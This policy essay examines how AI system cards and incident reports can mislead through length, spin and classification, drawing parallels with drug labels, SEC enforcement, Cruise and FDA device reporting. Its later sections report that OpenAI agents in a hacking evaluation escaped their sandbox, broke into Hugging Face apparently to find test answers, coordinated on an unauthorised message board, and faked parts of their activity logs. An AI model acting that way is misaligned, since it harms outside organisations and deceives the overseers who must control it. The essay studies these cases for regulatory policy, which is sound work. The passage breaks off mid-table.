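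The three researchers warned that the excess "may induce information overload and reduce physician comprehension", but they counted what was on the labels and didn't test what doctors took from them. Evidence on prescribers is thinner, but it suggests that they respond to a warning that stands out. The FDA's strongest warnings appear in a box near the top of the label. *A comparison of the labeling of antineoplastic and supportive medicines* cites a study in which American use of febuxostat, a gout drug, fell significantly after the FDA added such a box. Some of the fall may be due to doctors hearing about the risk elsewhere.

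The boxed warning also works by leaving information out. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* covers 1,164 labels, of which fewer than a third had a boxed warning. The boxes contained 460 different terms for adverse reactions, compared with 2,961 in the ordinary lists. In a commentary on Duke's study, Cheng and Guglielmo, two pharmacists at the UCSF School of Pharmacy, called for labels to rank warnings by priority. Duke told Psychiatric News that he wanted the FDA to keep reassessing listed reactions with no clear causal link to the drug, and to define "minor" effects so that manufacturers could drop some of them.

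### How long it takes to read a system card

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both, as revised two days after release, has pages numbered up to 317. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a month later, has a contents list that goes up to page 79. Both average about 1,800 characters a page, so comparing their page counts is fair.

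The word counts below are based on six characters per word, including spaces, and the reading times on 200 words a minute, which is probably faster than a newcomer reads technical prose. The page counts for each subject are approximate and come from the contents lists.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 317 | 79 |
| Words | 97,000 | 24,000 |
| Time to read it all | 8 hours | 2 hours |
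| Pages on severe risks, including weapons and hacking | 54 | 48 |
| Pages on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 119 | 17 |
| Pages on the model's own welfare | 34 | No chapter |
| Pages on general abilities | 56 | No chapter |

The two cards differ much less on severe risks than on everything else. An emergency official could read the chapters on those risks in Anthropic's card in about an hour and twenty minutes, though some of the supporting evidence is in the chapter on alignment. Finding the right chapters also takes some effort because the contents list is seven pages long.

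Developers also publish new cards often. Anthropic followed its June card with cards for Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 card on 9 July and an update on 6 August. That makes six cards from two companies in twelve weeks, or about two a month, not counting an earlier preview of the GPT-5.6 card. Reading two cards a month would take ten hours if one were as long as Anthropic's June card and the other as long as OpenAI's July card. Other developers' cards and the confidential summaries sent to California's emergency office would add to this. An official who can spare half an hour for each card would get through about 6% of the longer one and a quarter of the shorter one.

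Most officials would read the opening pages and stop. Both companies' openings take about five minutes to read, and both contain substantive findings. Anthropic's two-page summary includes its judgement that Mythos 5 falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and the admission that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". OpenAI begins with the six things it considers most important. The first is mainly about hacking, but it also includes the finding that GPT-5.6 is more inclined than its predecessor to do things that users didn't ask for, although OpenAI says the rates remain low. A procurement officer could easily miss that finding, even on page 1, because it is in a paragraph that begins with cybersecurity.

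### The case for long reports

Most officials will never read a system card, and perhaps they don't need to. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews major system cards in detail, does much of the reading for others. His review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, condenses what he counts as 319 pages into something a policy adviser could read over lunch. Specialists can also find what a developer has buried. Mowshowitz describes one safeguard as "buried inside the model card", and Anthropic reversed it within 48 hours of users objecting. To find such things, specialists need details that an official would skip, such as how many attempts the model had and which version the testers used.

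A short report may also contain less information. In his review of the preview card, *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz calls it "a light read" by his standards and says it lacks many things found in Anthropic's cards. The difference between 17 and 119 pages on alignment suggests he is right, although some of the 119 may be repetition.

These are good reasons to publish the long version, but specialists may still miss things. Investors had far more money at stake than anyone who reads system cards for a living, and they still missed changes in wording for months. Even Apple's investors seem to have missed a warning. Cohen told Harvard Magazine (2019) that the company's 2018 annual report warned about the trade war with China, and that the share price plummeted only when Apple announced the same thing publicly three or four weeks later. Mowshowitz says that he passes over material that hasn't changed much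 and skips other parts of a card this long. That is sensible, but it depends on knowing what has changed. Anthropic helps by including sections on how new results alter its last risk report, and he found one of these useful. California's confidential summaries have no outside reader like Mowshowitz.

Loughran and McDonald want companies to write more concise annual reports, but they reject the simplest fix, a page limit. A limit would probably work even less well for safety reports, because the developer would decide what to cut and would have a strong incentive to keep favorable results and drop unfavorable ones.

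## Spin: true statements that mislead

Spin is a choice of emphasis, wording, order or comparison that makes results look better than the evidence warrants, without a false statement. A safety report can disclose everything and still leave readers with the wrong idea if it buries a bad result in an appendix, or describes seven reassuring tests before the one that should worry people.

The virus example helps distinguish spin from several things that resemble it. In that example, the first result was 58, fuller testing gave 74, and extra safeguards were promised at 70.

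| What the developer does | What to call it |
|---|---|
| Writes "no result reached our threshold", knowing about the 74 | A lie |
| Never mentions that it tested the model on virus work | A plain omission |
| Writes "the model scored 58, below our threshold" and leaves out the 74 | A half-truth |
| Writes the same sentence in the summary and gives the 74 on page 212 | Spin |
| Gives the 74 in the summary and adds that it expects its filters to stop misuse | Honest optimism, if it believes this and shows why |

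The optimistic developer may be wrong about its filters, but its readers have the score and can discount the forecast. Half-truths are harder to distinguish from spin. A half-truth misleads by leaving something out, whereas a patient reader could find everything in the report that puts the 74 on page 212. Many flattering texts do both, and medical researchers, who have studied spin most, call both "spin".

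The difference between a half-truth and a plain omission has legal consequences. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2024, concerned a company whose subsidiary stored liquid fuels, including a heavy fuel oil that is typically about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. An investor sued under the main SEC rule against misleading statements.

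The Court ruled unanimously that this rule covers half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out a critical qualification. It doesn't cover pure omissions, even when another regulation required the company to disclose the missing fact. Investors therefore can't sue under this rule over silence alone, but the SEC can still enforce the other regulation.

California's SB 53 also bans misleading "statements", so a court might read it the same way. If so, a developer that wrote nothing about its virus tests would be safer under that ban than one that reported only the 58, though leaving the tests out might breach its separate duty to summarise its risk assessments.

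### Ten results and two summaries

Suppose a model takes ten tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer has promised extra safeguards if any score reaches a threshold of 70. The model scores 74 on virus work and 69 and 68 on two hacking tests, each 18 points more than the previous model. On the other seven tests it scores between 22 and 47 and doesn't beat the previous model on any of them. Its average over all ten is 45.

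One summary might read: "The model was below the threshold on nine of ten tests, with an average score of 45. On seven tests it did no better than its predecessor." Another might read: "The model crossed the threshold on virus work and came within two points of it on both hacking tests. All three scores rose by 18 points in a single generation."

Every sentence in both summaries is true, but an official who read the first would probably conclude that little had changed, while one who read the second would want to know what the developer was doing in response. Whether a summary is spin depends on what the reader has to decide, so checking each sentence for accuracy isn't enough. The first summary is spin because the promise applies if any test reaches 70. The average is therefore irrelevant, and counting the nine tests below the threshold draws attention away from the one above it.

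The second is also flawed because it leaves out the seven low scores, so a reader could conclude that the model was dangerous in every respect. The definition of spin used here covers only flattering accounts because developers usually gain from those, but an outside critic can slant results against the model.

A fair summary can be just as short: "The model reached the threshold on virus work, so we will add the safeguards we promised. It came within two points of the threshold on two hacking tests and was far below it on the other seven."

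A regulator could test for spin by giving officials a summary, asking what they would do, then showing them all ten results and asking again. If most of them became more worried, the summary was probably spin. Some people will change their answers just because they have seen more numbers, so a second group should start with the fair summary for comparison.

### Whether intent matters

In ordinary speech, accusing people of spin implies that they meant to mislead. Medical researchers use the term without that implication. The standard study, *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by the French epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues, counts reporting strategies as spin "whatever their motive".

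There is a reasonable case for keeping intent in the definition of spin. A developer that trusts its filters will write more about them. If officials call that spin, developers will take it as an accusation of dishonesty, and their lawyers will add even more caveats. Intent also helps predict what a developer will do next. One that misled readers by accident should correct the text when someone points out the problem, while one that did so deliberately will probably find another way to mislead them in its next report.

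An official who reads a misleading summary makes the same mistake whether or not its writers meant to mislead. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and the dozens of contributors to a 300-page report may not share one. People can also spin results without any commercial reason. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, published in June 2026, found spin more often in cancer trials with nonprofit funding, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other features of the trials. People who have spent a year building a model presumably want it to be safe, just as scientists want their treatments to work.

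It seems best to consider intent when deciding on a punishment, but not when deciding whether a report needs rewriting. SB 53's exemption for statements made reasonably and in good faith makes sense for fines, but an emergency official can still be misled by a statement that qualifies for it.

### Counting spin in medical trials

Spin is easier to detect in medicine because the main outcome a well-run clinical trial will measure, called the primary outcome, is chosen in advance. If the difference between the treatment and the comparison on that outcome isn't statistically significant, the trial hasn't shown that the treatment works. Researchers can then check whether the published paper implies that it does.

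Boutron's team examined 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome and a non-significant result. Two readers used a standard form to check each of these for passages that presented the treatment as beneficial anyway or distracted from the main result.

They found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts, the short summaries at the top of the papers, and in 29% of the results sections of the main text, where writers have to present the numbers. Almost a quarter of the abstracts had conclusions that discussed only the treatment's effectiveness. With 72 papers the estimates are rough (the 58% could plausibly be from 46% to 70%), but spin was most common in the part that a busy doctor is most likely to read.

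Later studies of other fields found similar rates. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 heart trials with non-significant main results and found spin in 48% of abstract conclusions. Writers often focused on a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients for which the result was significant. People also spin good results, though less often. Among reports of the myeloma trials, 9 of the 46 with a significant main result contained spin, compared with 14 of the 22 with a non-significant one.

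### What spin does to readers

Spin can influence even experienced readers. In 2014 Boutron's team tested this on 300 clinicians, all of whom had written up trials, run them or reviewed grant applications. Half read the published abstract of a cancer trial, which had a non-significant main result and spin in its conclusion. The others read a version the researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, readers of the original abstracts rated the treatment's likely benefit at 3.6 out of 10, against 2.9 for the others.

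The difference is small, and the confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero. The clinicians who read the spin also rated the trials as less rigorous, so some of them apparently noticed that something was wrong and still had a higher opinion of the treatment.

Lay readers seem to be more susceptible. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) gave news stories about drug research to 900 people from an online community of patients and carers. Those who read the original stories rated the chance of benefit 1.7 to 2.3 points higher, on the same ten-point scale, than those who read versions rewritten without spin. But the researchers also added cautions to the rewritten versions, for example that less than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients,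 so some of the effect must come from the new information, as with the drug facts box. When reading about AI testing, most officials are probably more like these lay readers than like the clinicians.

A Japanese trial had a more encouraging result. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) describe how their group showed 567 primary care doctors an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. Where an abstract didn't report the primary outcome properly, the researchers added it, so every doctor could compare the conclusion with the main result. On average, the overstatements didn't mislead the doctors. This suggests that a developer can make an overstated conclusion less misleading by putting the main result next to it.

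The group also compared doctors who had led clinical research with those who had not. The experienced researchers gave a suitably low rating to 67% of the overstated conclusions, compared with 49% for the other doctors. But they gave a suitably high rating to only 50% of the fair conclusions, compared with 60% for the others. Much of their apparent skill was general suspicion. If half of all abstracts were overstated, these figures imply that the experienced researchers would be right about 58% of the time and the others 54%. Similarly, an official who learns to distrust every safety report will catch more of the flattering ones but also dismiss sound ones.

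All this evidence comes from a small literature. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports, found only two that examined how spin affects readers, and only one of those considered an actual decision.

### Comparing what companies publish with what regulators know

Researchers can't detect an unpublished trial, or a paper that presents the wrong result as the main one, by comparing a paper's conclusion with its own main result. They need a record that the company didn't write for the public. American drug companies must send the FDA the plan for each trial before it begins, and the results of every trial when they apply for approval. The FDA's reviewers then reach their own conclusions about which trials succeeded.

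In 2008 the American psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues used these reviews to check 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had concluded that 37 of the trials did not have positive results, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). Medical journals accurately reported only four of those. The other 33 were either unpublished or published in a way that conflicted with the FDA's conclusion. The drugs beat a placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations in the trials in the FDA's files, but by 0.41 in the journals, about a third more.

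The 2022 study repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 others. Six of the remaining eight were never published.

The last two trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, are an example of spin. Neither had a significant result on its primary outcome. The published paper combined them and used a different statistical method for patients who had dropped out, which produced a significant result. The abstract featured that result, while the non-significant results of the separate trials began on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the FDA's figures, they found an effect of 0.10, small enough to be due to chance.

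Reporting had still improved. The overall exaggeration in the journals fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no biased reporting for the two newest drugs. They attribute much of the improvement to rules that made companies register trials publicly and report the results, but say lawsuits and bad publicity may have achieved much of it anyway.

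When the FDA turns down a drug, it explains its reasons to the company in a "complete response letter". For years it kept these letters confidential, while its European counterpart had to publish its reasons (Clinical Research News, *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA*, 2015). Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, had access to the letters. He and his colleagues compared 61 of them, sent between August 2008 and June 2013, with the companies' press releases about the same decisions (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015).

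The companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that 21% of the press releases contained nothing that matched the letter. The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason* (2015) reports that the releases matched only 14% of the FDA's statements of its reasons. Lurie told The Rheumatologist that most findings linking a drug to higher mortality "went unmentioned". In the terms used here, staying silent is a plain omission, and announcing a rejection with only the mildest of the reasons is a half-truth.

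Companies disclose even less when the FDA finds an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal in them. Most of the reasons concerned the science rather than the paperwork.

The FDA published a set of rejection letters in July 2025, and that September it posted 89 more and announced that it would release new ones in real time, according to the references in an article from Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to drugs. Investors and doctors can now make Lurie's comparison themselves soon after a rejection. No published study yet seems to have examined whether companies have become franker as a result.

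A public record doesn't stop spin on its own. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* examined 78 acupuncture trials with non-significant main results. Spin appeared in 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance and 17 of the 26 never registered, a difference that could easily be chance. Registration lets readers catch a misleading paper, but only if they look up the entry and compare it with the paper.

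Regulators are better placed to spot spin because they have the underlying results and employ people to read them. The review of spin research describes a study of antidepressants used for anxiety. Journals had published three unsuccessful trials with spin, but the FDA, which had the results, had already judged all three to be questionable or negative. California's emergency officials have only the developer's own account. The EU's AI Office is closer to the FDA's position because it has random samples and the power to test.

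### Tone and adjusted earnings

Financial researchers have tried to measure spin without a regulator's private file by comparing a company's words with its numbers. In 2014, Huang, Teoh and Zhang estimated how positive each company's earnings announcement should sound given its performance, risk and complexity, then measured how much more positive it was. Companies whose announcements were more positive than expected later had worse earnings and cash flow. Their share prices tended to rise at the announcement and fall back over the next two quarters, so investors seem to have believed the wording at first. Some managers may have been sincerely too hopeful, and the method can't distinguish them from managers who meant to mislead.

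The SEC, the American securities regulator, restricts one kind of spin in how companies report profit. Companies must follow standard accounting rules, but many also publish "adjusted" earnings, which leave out costs they consider unusual, such as the cost of closing a factory. Adjusted earnings can help investors compare one year with the next, but they also let a company announce a healthy profit in a year when it officially made a loss. Since 2003 the SEC has required a company that gives an adjusted figure in a filing or earnings release to give the official one "equal or greater prominence" and to show how it got from one to the other. Under SEC staff guidance, a company can break the rule by putting the adjusted figure first or setting it in bolder type.

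The rule applies even if every number is correct and nothing is missing. In 2018 the home security company ADT paid $100,000 to settle SEC charges that it had given adjusted figures more prominence than official ones. The SEC didn't have to show that anyone had lied or been misled, because it could see the problem on the page. A similar rule for safety reports would require a developer that puts the 58 in its summary to put the 74 there too. Such a rule would work less well for AI than for accounting, because AI has no standard measure that every developer must report.

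### Risks that had already happened

Public companies must also warn investors about risks. A company that writes "hackers could gain access to our systems" after hackers have done so makes a true but misleading statement. In October 2024 the SEC charged four technology companies over statements of this kind and others that played down a breach. All four had been breached by the hackers probably behind the attack on SolarWinds, an American software company whose Orion product was used to reach its customers. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024) sets out the findings.

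- Unisys described the risk as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. It paid $4 million.
- Avaya said that the hackers had read a "limited number" of its emails, but it knew they had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage. It paid $1 million.
- Check Point described intrusions only in general terms although it knew of this one. It paid $995,000.
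- Mimecast didn't disclose what kind of code the hackers had taken or how many encrypted credentials they had accessed. It paid $990,000.

The SEC accused the companies of negligence, so it didn't need to prove that they meant to deceive anyone. They settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Check Point's case is the borderline one, because the company had admitted that intrusions happened. It told investors that "We regularly face attempts by others to gain unauthorized access" and that it encountered intrusions from time to time, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. Willkie's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions with Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024) notes that the SEC went further here than before by finding a warning misleading because it was generic. Two SEC commissioners, Peirce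 and Uyeda, objected to the four cases because they thought the charges relied on details that weren't important to investors, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*. Their objection has some force, because penalizing companies for missing details also encourages them to pad their disclosures.

No court ruled on the four cases because the companies settled, and the SEC had little success in the related case it took to court. In 2023 it had sued SolarWinds itself and the company's head of information security, accusing them of overstating the company's security and understating known risks. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. In July 2024 a federal judge threw out most of the claims, including those about press releases, blog posts and podcasts, which he considered "non-actionable corporate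 puffery", or praise too vague to sue over. He allowed only the claims about a security statement on the company's website, which made specific assertions about passwords and access controls. In 2025 the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had followed several of the practices in that statement.

On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case for good. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes this as an exercise of discretion. Tannenbaum and colleagues see a wider shift away from cases about subtle disclosure problems and toward cases about serious misstatements that harm investors. They warn that a later administration could reverse this shift and that private investors can still sue.

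California's Attorney General could face the same difficulty with safety reports. "Risk is very low" resembles the blog posts more than the password policy, and a court might well find it too vague to be misleading. "The model scored 58 after our fullest testing" is specific enough that someone could check it, and prove it false if the testers had already seen a 74. A ban on misleading statements therefore gives a cautious developer a reason to choose the vaguer sentence, unless another rule requires the developer to report the score.

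## Incident reports and the power to classify

An incident report should leave less room for vagueness than a system card because it describes something that has already happened. A developer that writes "risk is very low" in a system card is making a forecast that may be impossible to check for years. If a model has broken into another company's computers, the report can give the date and the victim, and there is usually a log to check it against.

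Whoever reports an event often decides whether it counts as an incident, which category it belongs in and how to describe it. Companies can mislead readers through any of these decisions without writing anything false, as the records on medical devices and driverless cars show.

### Staplers, miscoded deaths and a robotaxi

American manufacturers must tell the FDA when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. The FDA puts these reports in a public database called MAUDE, where surgeons and researchers look for dangerous products.

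From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers file periodic summaries instead of individual reports on problems it considered well understood. These summaries, filed under a scheme called alternative summary reporting, didn't appear in MAUDE, the agency's public database. The idea was reasonable, since reviewers learn very little from yet another report of a known fault. But Kaiser Health News (2019), in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices*, found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the summaries since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, the summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions while MAUDE showed 84 reports of injury or malfunction, so a surgeon who searched MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of the total.

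No manufacturer had to lie for this to happen, and the FDA had the full figures throughout. The agency ended the scheme in 2019 and released records of 5.7 million incidents. A newer scheme still lets manufacturers summarize many malfunctions, but the summaries go into MAUDE and state how many events each one covers.

An event can also be filed in the wrong category. Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*, used software to search the written descriptions in MAUDE for language suggesting that the patient had died, then compared those descriptions with the category the reporter had chosen. They estimated that about 31,500 reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020, or 23% of all reports in which a patient had died, were filed as an injury, a malfunction or something else.

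Some of these choices may be defensible, because a patient can die of something unrelated to the device. But the FDA routinely reviews every report filed as a death and doesn't do the same for the much larger number filed as malfunctions, so a manufacturer that picks the milder category also makes it less likely that anyone will check that choice.

The third decision is how to describe the incident, and the robotaxi company Cruise lost its business because of how it made that decision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour as it tried to pull over.

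Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended at the first stop, but Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection may have stopped some officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety agency also left it out.

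The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny amount compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors, Cruise's owner, had spent on the company. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

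Quinn Emanuel blamed poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, and did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive regulators. The regulators were still able to act because a complete recording existed and they could demand it.

### Hospitals that collect more than they can read

A regulator might respond to all this by requiring reports of everything, as hospitals have tried to do. Staff in England and Wales were sending well over a million reports a year to a national database when Macrae (2016) wrote *The problem with incident reporting*. He argues that health services copied incident reporting from aviation but came to value the quantity of reports more than what anyone learned from them. Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian doctor who studies patient safety, called these systems "frustrating" in the titles of editorials in 2008 and 2021. He argues that hospitals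 spend so much effort gathering reports that they have little left for investigating them or fixing the causes.

Even a large number of incident reports can miss most of the harm. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with harm that reviewers had found in Medicare patients' records. Staff had reported only 14% of it, and they often didn't recognise the harm as something they were supposed to report. As with the lists of side effects on drug labels, a higher count may reflect more candid reporting rather than more danger.

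Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States send about 100,000 reports a year to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. At least two experienced analysts screen each report, normally within three working days. Many of the analysts are retired pilots or controllers. They alert people who can fix urgent hazards, combine reports of the same event and select some reports for fuller analysis. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Separate investigators handle accidents.

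Macrae's main point is that airlines' safety specialists treat a report as a reason to investigate, especially if it surprises them, rather than relying on it as a statistic. They need to know enough to be surprised by the right things. It also helps that the reporter is usually an individual with a career to protect, because a promise of leniency may not have the same effect on a company, which also has lawyers and a share price.

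### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and meant to keep the models inside an isolated test environment. Some of the agents, meaning copies of the models working on their own, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

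Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried it out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that no law required either company to tell the public.

OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. These limits matter because the trouble started earlier. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*,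 Constantin (2026) reports that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI disclosed this itself, which limits the comparison with Cruise, but the outside investigators couldn't follow it up.

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it also changed how it understood the incident, seeing it first as mainly a security issue and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer didn't intend, to solve hard tasks. Either label will lead an official to ask whether OpenAI has repaired the test environment, but "misalignment" will also lead them to ask whether the same model might do something similar elsewhere, which seems the more important question.

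A smaller incident in May shows how much an incident's apparent seriousness depends on how it is described. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems, a public software registry, only for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), the organisation that runs RubyGems had to suspend new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files. The tasks themselves may have been harmless, but the registry's staff still had to deal with the disruption.

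### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

Under SB 53, developers have to report only a "critical safety incident". On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

The definition has four categories, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare with the breach. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the lowest level, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all of these conditions hold:

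- The model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets the second condition, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skill and not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. They consider the third condition the hardest to meet, since the breach did limited damage and was far from causing mass casualties. It was unclear in July whether the breach met the first condition, because, they wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

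METR and Redwood supplied some of that evidence in late August, about two weeks after Snow told legislators that the incident didn't qualify. They reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The incident might still have failed the third condition. But a state official had to classify the breach before the necessary facts were public, and they came out only because OpenAI chose to let investigators in. As Arnold and Llerena argue, reports are meant to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is filed.

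Hugging Face couldn't easily have got around the problem. The California Legislature also had the office set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but the same definition applies. Even a qualifying report would have given the state little information, because the law requires little more than the date and a short description. The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

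The emergency office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is sensible, but it's hard to see why the law should exclude the breach in which the AI carried out the attack without anyone telling it to.

### What European officials heard, and what the attorneys general demanded

European law is broader but less clear. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", and notes that filing a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI notified the office about Hugging Face but filed no formal report about RubyGems or about a German website that its agents had turned into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading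 "serious" fairly narrowly.

Lawyers disagree about whether it had to report even the first incident. Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition arguably leaves out a breach that caused no death or injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission says cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. How the Act applies to unreleased models is also disputed. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers' duties begin with a model's main training run, while a legal scholar she interviewed sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release.

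The AI Office could at least ask for more information. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations, had both handed over documents voluntarily. The EU is now investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on the same report.

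On 3 August, fifteen American attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They had to base their account on press reports and the two companies' own statements. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of record, including material on earlier incidents and any concerns about the safety of its testing. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop evaluations of this kind until it could show it had them under control. The letter mentions consumer-protection and data-privacy law but doesn't rely on any duty to report AI incidents. California's attorney general has announced a separate investigation.

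Governments elsewhere have had to rely on what the companies chose to tell them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

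### Proposals for a lower threshold

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI did not support the bill until after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants to limit the definition of a serious incident to behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

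*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes requiring developers to report near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 study, defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The GovAI brief also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, and for rules on what data developers must keep and on tracing agents to the company that runs them. It recommends follow-up to make sure that developers fix what failed and share the lessons. It also proposes piloting safe harbours, which would encourage candour by giving some legal protection to companies that report early.

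Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on what officials could learn from an event. A developer would report an event if it was unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field, or revealed a failure of safety or security. An agency would have the power to adjust these criteria as it learned more.

The table applies each definition to three events involving OpenAI's agents. The answers are judgements based on public information, except for the state's view of SB 53.

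| Rule | Escapes seen in late May | RubyGems | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
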